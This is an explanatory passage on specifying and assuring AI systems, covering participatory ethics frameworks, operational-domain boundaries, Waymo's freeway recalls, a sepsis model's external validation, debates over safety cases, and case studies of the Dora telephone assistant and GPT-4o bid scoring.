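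More participation doesn't always produce a better list of values. The drivers who attend a meeting may not represent those who work nights, and future generations can't attend. A fixed principle of justice gives absent groups some protection if someone applies it on their behalf. But a template written by academics may omit something that matters locally, such as a religious rule about who may help a person undress. For a service that affects a whole city, it would make sense to start with fixed principles and let the people affected add to them but not remove any.

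### Are principles too vague to bind anyone?

Munn calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, as Porter and colleagues report. In Munn's view, people can endorse "fairness" without agreeing on what it requires, engineers can ignore the principles in their daily work, and nobody enforces them.

Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, has a specific place to argue about trade-offs, and allows for the detailed work on training data that Munn prefers. They also expect ethics to become harder for engineers to ignore as regulators adopt it.

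The reply is only partly convincing. It is now possible to say exactly what is wrong with a robo-taxi service that leaves taxi drivers with only risk, which is a real improvement on a general promise of fairness. But Porter and colleagues admit that what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy is still open to debate, so two honest teams could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions. Stopping a service also depends on a regulator, or a council that refuses a licence, because a template has no power to do so.

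The charge of vagueness applies less to the dressing robot, because testers can check its rules. However, Townsend and colleagues warn that privacy rules may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. A robot could obey every rule about curtains and still send video of an undressed user to its support team. They also cite Alan Turing's observation that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. In practice, the team stops adding exceptions when further changes no longer seem to improve the rule.

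### Can powerful groups control the discussion?

The developer, the operator and the council have more staff and better information than the taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues recognise that such groups could keep rejecting any arrangement that doesn't put their interests first. They respond that if powerful groups control the decision to the disadvantage of others, the disadvantaged groups could reasonably reject that decision, so the service would fail the test. As safeguards, they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose.

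Requiring everyone's agreement protects weaker groups from being outvoted. Suppose a panel gives one seat each to passengers, local residents, taxi drivers, the service's workers, the developer, the operator and the council. The last four all have a financial interest in the service and could outvote the other three in a simple vote.

But a unanimity rule also gives the operator a veto. The operator could call a charge of £1.50 a trip an "unpalatable compromise" and threaten to take the service to another city. The independent ethicist might have to decide whether that objection is reasonable, while the operator pays the ethicist's fee. PRAISE does not specify who should appoint the ethicist or what happens if the discussion fails.

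Porter and colleagues want participants to receive information that is true, relevant, clear and sufficient, and they note that too much information can hide a developer's intentions. The drivers' representative will struggle to challenge a 400-page technical report in a two-week consultation. A council could pay for the drivers to have their own adviser, and publish every objection with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, so that a regulator could see whether the same group's objections were always rejected.

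### Does following human values make a system safe?

Khlaaf argues that much work on AI confuses safety with "value alignment", which means designing AI to pursue human values and goals. In engineering terms, what stakeholders want from a system is a system requirement, whereas a safety requirement is meant to prevent harm, including harm that arises when the system works as intended. Khlaaf argues that confusing the two has let developers "abdicate safety" by showing only that a system does what it was intended to do.

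In Khlaaf's example, an automated car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still violate the safety requirement.

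The same problem can arise with the dressing robot. It could follow its curtain rules, closing the curtains to protect the user's privacy as everyone wanted, and the user could then trip in the dark. A hazard analysis could add the requirement that the robot turn on a light first. Even *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which presents research on formal logic for such rules, includes the caveat that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review. A developer should therefore not present a record of perfect rule-following as proof of safety.

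Porter and colleagues instead regard safety as part of ethics, because avoiding harm is one ethical concern among several. Habli and colleagues share this view, which is partly why they put the ethics argument at the top of BIG. They add that other values can affect safety directly. For example, human oversight is a weak safeguard if people can't effectively overrule the AI system.

These positions are more compatible than they first appear. PRAISE has a separate argument about hazards and requires evidence that the developer has controlled them, so it does not equate good intentions with safety. Khlaaf's objection applies much more strongly to a developer who says that a model is safe because it follows its instructions or shares its users' values.

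A safety requirement cannot avoid value judgements either. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes about 48 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. At 3 metres per second squared, the distance is about 32 metres. If the limit on how hard other drivers must brake were 3 rather than 2, a robo-taxi could change lanes with less space behind it, so its passengers might arrive sooner while other drivers had to brake harder. The distances can be calculated, but someone has to choose the limit. Khlaaf's wording also protects only road users travelling at legal speeds. A motorcyclist slightly over the speed limit can be hurt just as badly, and a developer should have to justify leaving that person out.

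## How is a specification checked, and what happens when it no longer holds?

In aviation, errors in the specification cause more accidents than errors in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. They trace accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements cover all the hazards. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

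### Checks before the system goes into service

SACE (Hawkins et al.) requires developers to validate the operational domain model and the operating scenarios, and to record the results. Developers can use several kinds of check, but each misses some kinds of error.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by varied stakeholders | Missing people, tasks and workarounds | Anything that no reviewer has met or thinks to mention |
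| Simulation | Dangerous timing and combinations of known elements | Elements that nobody put into the simulator |
| Comparison with field data | Events that nobody imagined | Rare events, new sites, and objects the sensors can't detect |
| A separate argument for confidence | Context statements with weak or missing evidence | Mistakes that everyone involved shares |

Reviewers are most useful when they know different things. If five reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing that an office robot's domain model omits fire drills, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But five engineers who have never worked in the building share the same gap in knowledge, so they may well all miss it. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend describing scenarios in a strict format. Without one, two people who read "the robot meets a person at a corner" may picture different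 speeds and unknowingly approve different scenarios.

A simulator can run thousands of versions of that meeting and find one in which the robot can't stop in time. But it won't reveal that the office has glass doors if its programmers left them out. Field data might reveal the doors, because staff will report a robot that drives into one. The robot's own log may be less helpful, since a lidar that can't detect glass records an open corridor. Engineers therefore need an independent record of what was there.

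The separate arguments for confidence belong at the black squares in a SACE diagram. The argument about the operating context has to cite the validation reports, so that a reviewer can see if only one meeting of three engineers, for example, supports the claim that the list of scenarios is complete. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### When the system leaves its domain

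Systems sometimes operate outside even a well-checked domain. Stage 7 of SACE covers the argument that a system stays safe when this happens.

Engineers start by assessing what could go wrong outside the domain. They describe the relevant surroundings, perhaps in a table that compares them with conditions inside the domain, and look for hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers can only analyse surroundings they can imagine. Safe operation also depends on whether the existing sensors give the system enough information about the surroundings outside the domain.

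The system then has to detect when it is leaving its domain. In one of SACE's examples, a car can drive itself only on motorways, and an accident forces traffic onto a minor road. The car has to detect that the diversion takes it out of its domain. Some limits are hard to detect directly, so developers use a proxy. For example, a car with a rainfall limit might treat the rapid setting of its automatic wipers as that limit. This is acceptable if the wipers reach the rapid setting in rain lighter than the limit, because the car will then respond too early rather than too late.

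A system's domain can also have gaps. A system for finding tumours might have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A 50-year-old is outside its domain, even though some younger and older patients are inside it.

Hawkins and colleagues list four situations to check: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system may make three kinds of error, which gives 12 combinations. It may recognise the boundary too early or too late, get it wrong altogether, or hold on to its answer for too long or too short a time. A car at the edge of a rain shower might switch its autonomy off and on every few seconds, so it may be safer for the car to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum period.

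The next step is to check the transitions. A system can be inside or outside its domain and operating autonomously or not, which gives four states and 12 possible transitions between them. Two of these should never happen, because in both the system switches on its autonomy outside the domain. Transitions that look safe may also need attention. For example, an autonomous ship breaks none of its rules by handing control to its crew in a wide channel, but the crew may not be ready to steer.

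Finally, developers need a minimum-risk strategy, which determines how the system responds once it is outside the conditions it was specified for. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car can't stop extreme weather, so it needs another plan. Satellites have "safe modes", in which they protect basic functions and listen for instructions.

Handing control to a person has a poor record. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 108 km/h, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency.

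The developer must then produce evidence that the system carries out the strategy. The strategy also depends on which risks people will accept, and the engineers who judge this are often not the people who bear the risk. Hawkins and colleagues want the basis for that judgement documented and communicated.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, the robo-taxi company owned by Google's parent, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, its cars were off freeways everywhere except in tests with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction.

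Waymo described the first incidents in a filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
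| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls 3,871 vehicles and updates their software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November; Waymo stops driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalls 4,488 vehicles |

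California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited a car that tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic.

Whether this is a Stage 7 problem depends on where the domain ends. If the domain excludes closed lanes, the cars crossed its boundary without responding properly. If it includes them, the cars made dangerous decisions in conditions that the safety claim covered. A freeway service would still encounter roadworks if its domain excluded them, because, as TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) points out, they are a daily feature of American freeways.

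According to Waymo's July filing, its cars had earlier entered construction zones because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first cause is a failure to recognise a boundary. Better cone detection would do little in the second case, where the car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard. The June update addressed both causes by improving recognition and giving construction zones more priority.

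Waymo also made changes to identify planned closures better. A list of planned roadworks is a useful proxy for the boundary, but it won't include a lane that police close after a crash. A line of police cars slowing the traffic is even harder to identify, because the boundary moves.

If a car enters a zone anyway, the update makes it slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for these cases. These measures resemble a minimum-risk strategy. Stopping at once might not be safer, since the car could block an emergency vehicle or be in the path of a lorry leaving the site.

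The evidence that the fixes worked was apparently too weak. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered such lanes three days later. A few days without an entry would have proved little, because eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, and even a useless update would have had a roughly even chance of three days without one. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all, and longer if entries tend to cluster, as they did in April and May.

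A narrower domain finally stopped the entries. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo had also narrowed its domain in the spring, after a recall over flooded roads. It tightened the weather limits on its service while it developed a permanent remedy, according to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026). Narrowing a domain reduces ridership and revenue, but it takes effect at once and doesn't depend on improving the software.

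### What an 82 per cent reduction leaves out

Waymo had strong safety figures when California called its freeway service an "imminent hazard". The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

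These are good reasons to think that the service reduces the total number of injuries. They are weak evidence of safety in closed lanes, because the cars spend so little time there. Suppose human drivers would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over the whole distance. With 82 per cent fewer, Waymo would have had about 194. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 ran through a closed lane, and that Waymo's cars crashed there 100 times as often as a human driver does on an ordinary road. That would add about 11 crashes, and the reduction would still be 81 per cent.

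Crash figures also leave out near misses. Rivers reports that none of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or an injury, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each entry had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. Road workers are the most exposed. They may be on foot a few metres from the car and gain nothing from its safer driving elsewhere, so their individual risk needs its own estimate.

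An average can also hide differences between places. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the crash rate in the insurers' study was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes firm conclusions difficult. The 270 million miles were driven before the October incidents, on earlier versions of the software.

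The figures above don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people at roadworks, because they don't include how often human drivers enter closed lanes per mile driven past them. A developer who wants to claim that its cars are safe around roadworks should collect that number and report entries into closed lanes as well as crashes.

### What should reopen a specification

Unexpected incidents are a reason to review a specification, but someone may get hurt in one. Several kinds of change should therefore prompt a review before an incident happens.

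| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Teenagers join a chatbot meant for adults | Who could suffer harm, and how badly |
| New site | A robo-taxi service moves from Phoenix to London | Domain model, scenarios and local traffic rules |
| Model update | A supplier replaces the model behind a hospital's software | Test results, and whether the safeguards still work |
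| New tool | An assistant that drafted medicine lists can now send them | System boundary, hazards and human checks |

Giving a model a new tool can change the risk even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, doctors caught 95 per cent of the medicines that a model left out of patients' lists. If the hospital lets the model send lists straight to the pharmacy, doctors no longer catch any of these omissions, so 20 times as many reach patients.

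Model updates are harder to manage because a supplier can make them without notice. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that a conventional safety case stays mostly stable until the next design change or certification. They contrast this with a product that includes another company's model, whose configuration the product's owner can't freeze. Developers may also learn what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues want the safety case to draw continually on test results and monitoring.

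This works only if someone has decided in advance which results matter. For each assumption, a hospital could record the result that would show it to be false, such as doctors correcting fewer than 90 per cent of the omissions planted in a monthly check. Without such a limit, a team can explain away each bad month.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospitals which patients were developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

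*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. The result was 63 per cent, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552) while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

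The setting may not explain the whole gap, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The differing definitions are themselves a specification problem, because a hospital that reads "predicts sepsis" needs to know which definition the developer used and when the prediction has to arrive.

The later paper *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did about as well as chance on predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such a model could look accurate over a whole hospital stay and still be of little use to a doctor who needs an early warning.

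The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has a slightly different model and needs its own test results.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

This checking takes time and money, and critics doubt that the resulting documents prevent accidents. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. The fleet had a recently completed safety case when one aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

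*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. It also left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of service, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

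Leveson (2011), who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, so Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The same bias can lead an author to leave a group of people or a condition out of the specification because including it would make safety harder to show.

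Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warn that assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques or fail to communicate its claims. They criticise international commitments on frontier AI for concentrating on malicious users of powerful future systems, because imperfect AI could cause unemployment, poorer work and mistrust of institutions without any malicious user. They also think engineers often draw system boundaries too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm. For an AI service, they would extend the boundary to include how updates reach customers, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024.

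Defenders answer that the Nimrod's bad safety case is no reason to abandon good ones. Haddon-Cave's review also proposed keeping safety cases, but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Bloomfield and Rushby think an assurance case gives other people something definite to challenge, and their stricter version, Assurance 2.0, explicitly considers biased judgement. Lee and colleagues see a similar benefit for AI, where people often discuss harms before any have occurred. Writing down claims, evidence and a baseline for comparison makes those discussions easier to check.

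The first reply is only partly satisfying. If defenders blame every failure on bad practice, no accident can count as evidence against the method, and regulators have to work with the safety cases that companies actually write. The reply to Leveson is better, because a developer can appoint a separate team to look for flaws in the case and publish what it finds. That team may not have the time or independence to succeed, however.

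Even Habli and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence to settle the argument. Comparing accident rates before and after adoption doesn't help much, because new laws, inspectors and equipment often arrived at the same time.

A direct trial of safety cases would be impractical for rare accidents. Suppose plants without safety cases have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group, equivalent to 1,000 plants running for 47 years.

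In a smaller experiment, researchers could remove a group of people or an operating condition from a real specification, then compare how often reviewers notice the omission with and without a structured safety case. This would test the defenders' claim that the structure helps people find mistakes, though it wouldn't measure lives saved.

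## What does a full specification look like for a real system?

Researchers have published assurance arguments for two real AI systems in enough detail to fill in most of a specification. One system calls patients after eye surgery, and the other helps score companies' bids for government contracts. Neither team used the six elements set out earlier, so the tables below separate what the researchers wrote from what a reader has to infer.

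### A telephone call after cataract surgery

Dora is an automated assistant that talks with patients by telephone. Ufonia, a company spun out of Oxford University, developed it to replace routine calls by clinicians. Its most widely used script is for people who have had a cataract removed. Dora asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across a person's sight), then recommends whether a clinician should review the patient. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora by 2023. The University of York, a partner in later research on Dora, reports that the system has conducted over 60,000 NHS appointments.

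In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE, the pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, to Dora. This was the pattern's first trial on a real product. In four workshops, they discussed benefits, risks, limits on people's autonomy and whether all of these were fairly distributed. Before judging fairness, they wrote down the assumptions behind their earlier claims, such as that consistent calls lead to better health. They also looked for supporting evidence, including patient surveys and cost studies.

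The participants were mainly the six authors, three of whom worked for Ufonia. Kaas and colleagues planned to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later. The published findings are therefore the team's own view of what these groups stand to gain or lose.

| Group | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent checks, convenience, no travel costs and, for some, no human prejudice | A missed complication, difficulty expressing themselves, biased speech software, loss of privacy |
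| Clinicians | Fewer repetitive calls and more time for skilled work | Burnout from seeing only difficult cases, less practice for trainees, unclear legal liability |
| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, more capacity, a better reputation | Too many referrals, problems linking IT systems, legal and financial trouble |
| Developer | Profit and reputation | Legal, financial and security problems, complaints that spread quickly |

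The evidence is much better for some of these entries than others. In a survey of 170 patients, 56 per cent gave Dora 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. The benefits to clinicians depend on what the hospital does with the time saved. If the hospital replaces ten easy calls with ten difficult patients, the clinician may end up more exhausted.

Clinicians also have little control over Dora. Hospitals decide whether to use it, and once a list of patients has gone to Ufonia, a clinician has less opportunity to intervene. Kaas and colleagues recognise that this is partly a result of Dora's efficiency, since it can call 80 patients at once and nobody could supervise all those conversations live. They worry that a clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for harm despite having little control.

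Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a group that bears risk without enough benefit. But this finding assumes that the limits on autonomy are not "undue", and the team could not settle what "undue" means in a health service where clinicians already follow many procedures they did not choose. They also left open how to compare unlike things, such as better health for patients and lost skills for trainees. They did not consider environmental damage, and they still wanted to compare Dora's safety with that of calls made by people.

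The team proposed that patients could ask for a human caller or have a number to ring with concerns, and that hospitals could clarify who is responsible when Dora is wrong. To its credit, the team identified problems for clinicians and for patients who struggle with the telephone, even though the developer provided half the staff for the exercise. But no one took part as a frontline clinician, and someone in that role might have found the limits on autonomy unacceptable.

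The specification for Dora would look roughly like this:

| Element | From Kaas and colleagues | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer | Relatives who help patients with the call |
| Individual or collective concern | Fair distribution between groups, with no numerical limit | A limit on missed complications for each patient group, and a check for faults that affect many calls |
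| Context of use | Routine calls to a patient's own phone, with staff choosing the patients and clinicians seeing those with possible problems | The patient can hear the call, understands English and believes it is genuine |
| System boundary | Speech recognition, dialogue and synthetic voice, partly from other suppliers, plus Ufonia's checks on the calls | The case relies on the hospital having staff free to see flagged patients |
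| Impacts | The benefits and risks in the previous table | Anxiety after an unnecessary recall |
| Values | Doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, autonomy, justice and transparency | Who decides if patients and the hospital disagree |

The second row has the largest gap. Kaas and colleagues deliberately consider how benefit is shared as well as its total, but they do not say how many missed complications would be too many.

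### What later studies found

A UK study compared Dora's recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who had not seen them. Dora flagged 94 per cent of the patients who needed further management and cleared 86 per cent of the others. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* calls telephone follow-up the area of postoperative AI with the strongest clinical evidence, but says these results do not justify replacing conventional visits everywhere.

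Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested a Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients in Maastricht. One week after surgery, 87 of them had both a call from Dora and an ordinary telephone consultation. Dora flagged 51 patients, including the only one the clinicians had concerns about. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem that it detects, was therefore 100 per cent, but that figure is based on a single patient and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 100 per cent.

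Dora also failed to register two patients' reports of new floaters. It repeated the question, as designed, and both patients then said no, which Dora recorded. Its overall recommendations still flagged every patient whom a clinician listening to the recordings would have flagged, but the error shows that repeating a question can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Four weeks after surgery, the patients also visited the hospital. Dora had missed four people who turned out to need a change in their care. Three had no symptoms, and doctors found their complications only by examining the eye with a slit lamp, a type of microscope. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye.

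A clinician on the telephone would probably have missed the three patients without symptoms as well. Dora may therefore be as safe as a clinician's call but less safe than a hospital visit, and the safety case has to state which of the two it claims Dora matches. In a review of 1,015 Dora calls reported by Kaas and colleagues, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. If a hospital would otherwise have examined those patients in person, it is relying on Dora being as safe as a visit, which the Dutch results do not support.

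Hospitals have also used Dora for other purposes. In Leicester, it called 2,249 people who were waiting for orthopaedic or spinal surgery, and 11 per cent of them (about 250 people) could potentially come off the list, according to NHS England's *Using Artificial Intelligence enabled technology to telephone patients*. The main danger in this use is that a patient misunderstands a question and loses their place in the queue. The cataract studies did not test for this.

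### One safety case for the maker and one for the hospital

In England, two NHS standards divide the safety work on a product like Dora. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. This officer must currently be a registered health or care professional.

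The manufacturer produces a Clinical Safety Case Report, which sets out the risks, the safeguards in the product and any "transferred" controls (safeguards that the user has to provide). NHS organisations have the right to ask for the report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The hospital then has to assess how the system will work in its own setting, identify local risks and plan how to control them.

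For Dora, the division might look like this:

| Hazard | Ufonia's case under DCB0129 | The hospital's case under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Dora does not register that a patient is in pain | Tests of speech recognition and of what Dora does with unclear answers | A number that worried patients can ring |
| Nobody acts on a flagged call | Reports reach the hospital promptly and in full | Named staff read the reports within a set time |
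| A patient can't follow the call | A stated list of patients for whom Dora is unsuitable | Booking staff check the list before adding a patient |

The last row contains a transferred control. If Ufonia assumes that the hospital screens out patients with poor hearing, and the hospital assumes that Dora will detect when someone can't follow the conversation, neither organisation controls the risk, even though each safety case could look complete on its own.

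The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England describes them as mandatory, although the law only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a stronger duty to comply, including on IT suppliers.

NHS England is reviewing the standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, whose participants supported keeping the requirements mandatory but identified gaps on AI, interactions between complex systems and work that crosses organisations. It then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Among other things, it asked respondents whether safety assessments should explicitly cover accessibility and whether the standards should extend to connections with third-party systems. NHS England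 plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach before it revises the standards.

The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare and is introducing lifecycle monitoring for AI medical devices, as reported in National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. This monitoring could help when a product's users or software change after the original tests.

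### Adding patients who speak Turkish

Ufonia and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London are preparing a trial of Dora in ten languages other than English. Suppose the first row of Dora's specification changes to include patients who speak Turkish and little English. Other rows then have to change too, because the multilingual version will use a large language model for the conversation instead of the English version's rule-based software. Fixed rules will still turn the patient's symptoms into a recommendation, and clinicians will still review the reports.

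| Claim | Evidence from English calls | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dora detects patients who need a review | 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity | Needs new tests, because the language and the dialogue software are different |
| Patients answer and complete the call | 742 of 1,015 did | Needs new data |
| Patients find the call acceptable | A survey of 170 people | Needs a new survey |
| The same symptoms lead to the same recommendation | Fixed rules | Still holds, if Dora passes the right symptoms to the rules |
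| Flagged patients get the care they need | The hospital's existing process | Fails if no interpreter is available |

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a first step towards replacing this evidence. In May 2025 the researchers met seven Turkish-speaking adults who had used eye services in Britain, and played them a recorded call between Dora and a volunteer. They asked for first reactions before revealing that the caller was an AI, then played the recording again so the group could comment on the AI's speech.

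The group accepted the idea on conditions. Members worried about fraud, and one said that when a machine calls in English, "I just put the phone down". They wanted the hospital to tell them about the call in advance and Dora to prove it was genuine, perhaps by giving the patient's hospital number. They also wanted Dora to speak more slowly and understand regional dialects, and they asked for a promise that only their clinical team would hear what they said.

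These requests would add safeguards to both safety cases. Ufonia would have to test dialects, and the hospital would have to send the advance notice in Turkish. The discussion also revealed a benefit that Kaas and colleagues had not listed. Several members relied on their adult children to interpret and wanted to discuss their health in private, which a call in Turkish would allow.

A study of seven people can identify requirements but can't show that the system meets them. Sevgi and colleagues present their findings as a starting point for design. They note that they recruited everyone through a community charity, so more isolated people may have different needs.

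Testing sensitivity will be harder than asking for opinions, because it can be measured only in patients who have a problem. If Dora flagged all of 29 such Turkish-speaking patients, its developer could be 95 per cent confident that its sensitivity in Turkish was above 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of patients need a review, finding 29 would take about 580 Turkish-speaking patients, and ten languages would take 5,800 patients. If problems were as rare as in the first week of the Dutch trial, at 1 in 87, Turkish alone would take about 2,500. A trial that combined all the languages would be much smaller, but it could miss a failure in one language if results in the others were good.

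### Scoring bids when nobody knows the right score

Government agencies often have two people independently score each company's bid for a contract, using criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If the scores differ, the reviewers discuss them or a third person moderates. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of the two reviewers. The agency gave the model the bid and the scoring criteria but deliberately did not train it on past decisions. Such training might have made it agree with human reviewers by copying them rather than by judging the bid well.

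There is no answer key for this task. Earlier scores are only the opinions of earlier reviewers, who often disagreed. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the AI scores bids correctly. Their top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one on the relevant measures. They express this as a difference:

Marginal risk = risk with one AI and one human reviewer − risk with two human reviewers

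The claim holds if the result is zero or less. In the test, both kinds of pair scored 200 invented tenders. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8 per cent, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also argue that inconsistency stays below a fixed limit of 5 per cent, which they report with 95 per cent confidence. They conclude that the agency can safely adopt the AI alongside human reviewers or as a partial replacement for them.

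| Element | From Lee and colleagues | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Suppliers, human reviewers and the government agency | Suppliers' employees, taxpayers and people who use the service |
| Individual or collective concern | The overall rate of inconsistency | Results for each type of supplier, and repeated losses by the same one |
| Context of use | One AI and one person score bids against written criteria | Bids resemble the invented ones, and suppliers don't try to manipulate the model |
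| System boundary | GPT-4o, its instructions, the criteria and the human reviewer | The case relies on the model staying the same and on someone to resolve disagreements |
| Impacts | Nine kinds of risk, including fairness, privacy and cost, and less work for reviewers | The wrong supplier wins, or the service is poor |
| Values | The existing process and procurement policy set the standard | Whether the existing process was fair |

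The claim is sensible, since nobody can define what a perfect score from the AI would be, but the evidence for it is weaker. If 2.8 per cent refers to tenders, it means five or six out of 200, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. The reported confidence in a rate below 5 per cent seems possible only if each tender provided several separate scores to compare. The difference between the two kinds of pair is less than one tender, so it does not suggest that the AI improves consistency.

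Agreement between a person and an AI also doesn't show that either is accurate. Both might give high marks to a long, polished bid from a company that can't do the work. The reviewers in the test worked independently, but the system is also meant to give the human reviewer assessments and justifications. A reviewer who reads these first may simply adopt the AI's view. The consistency figures would then improve, but the agency would lose its second opinion.

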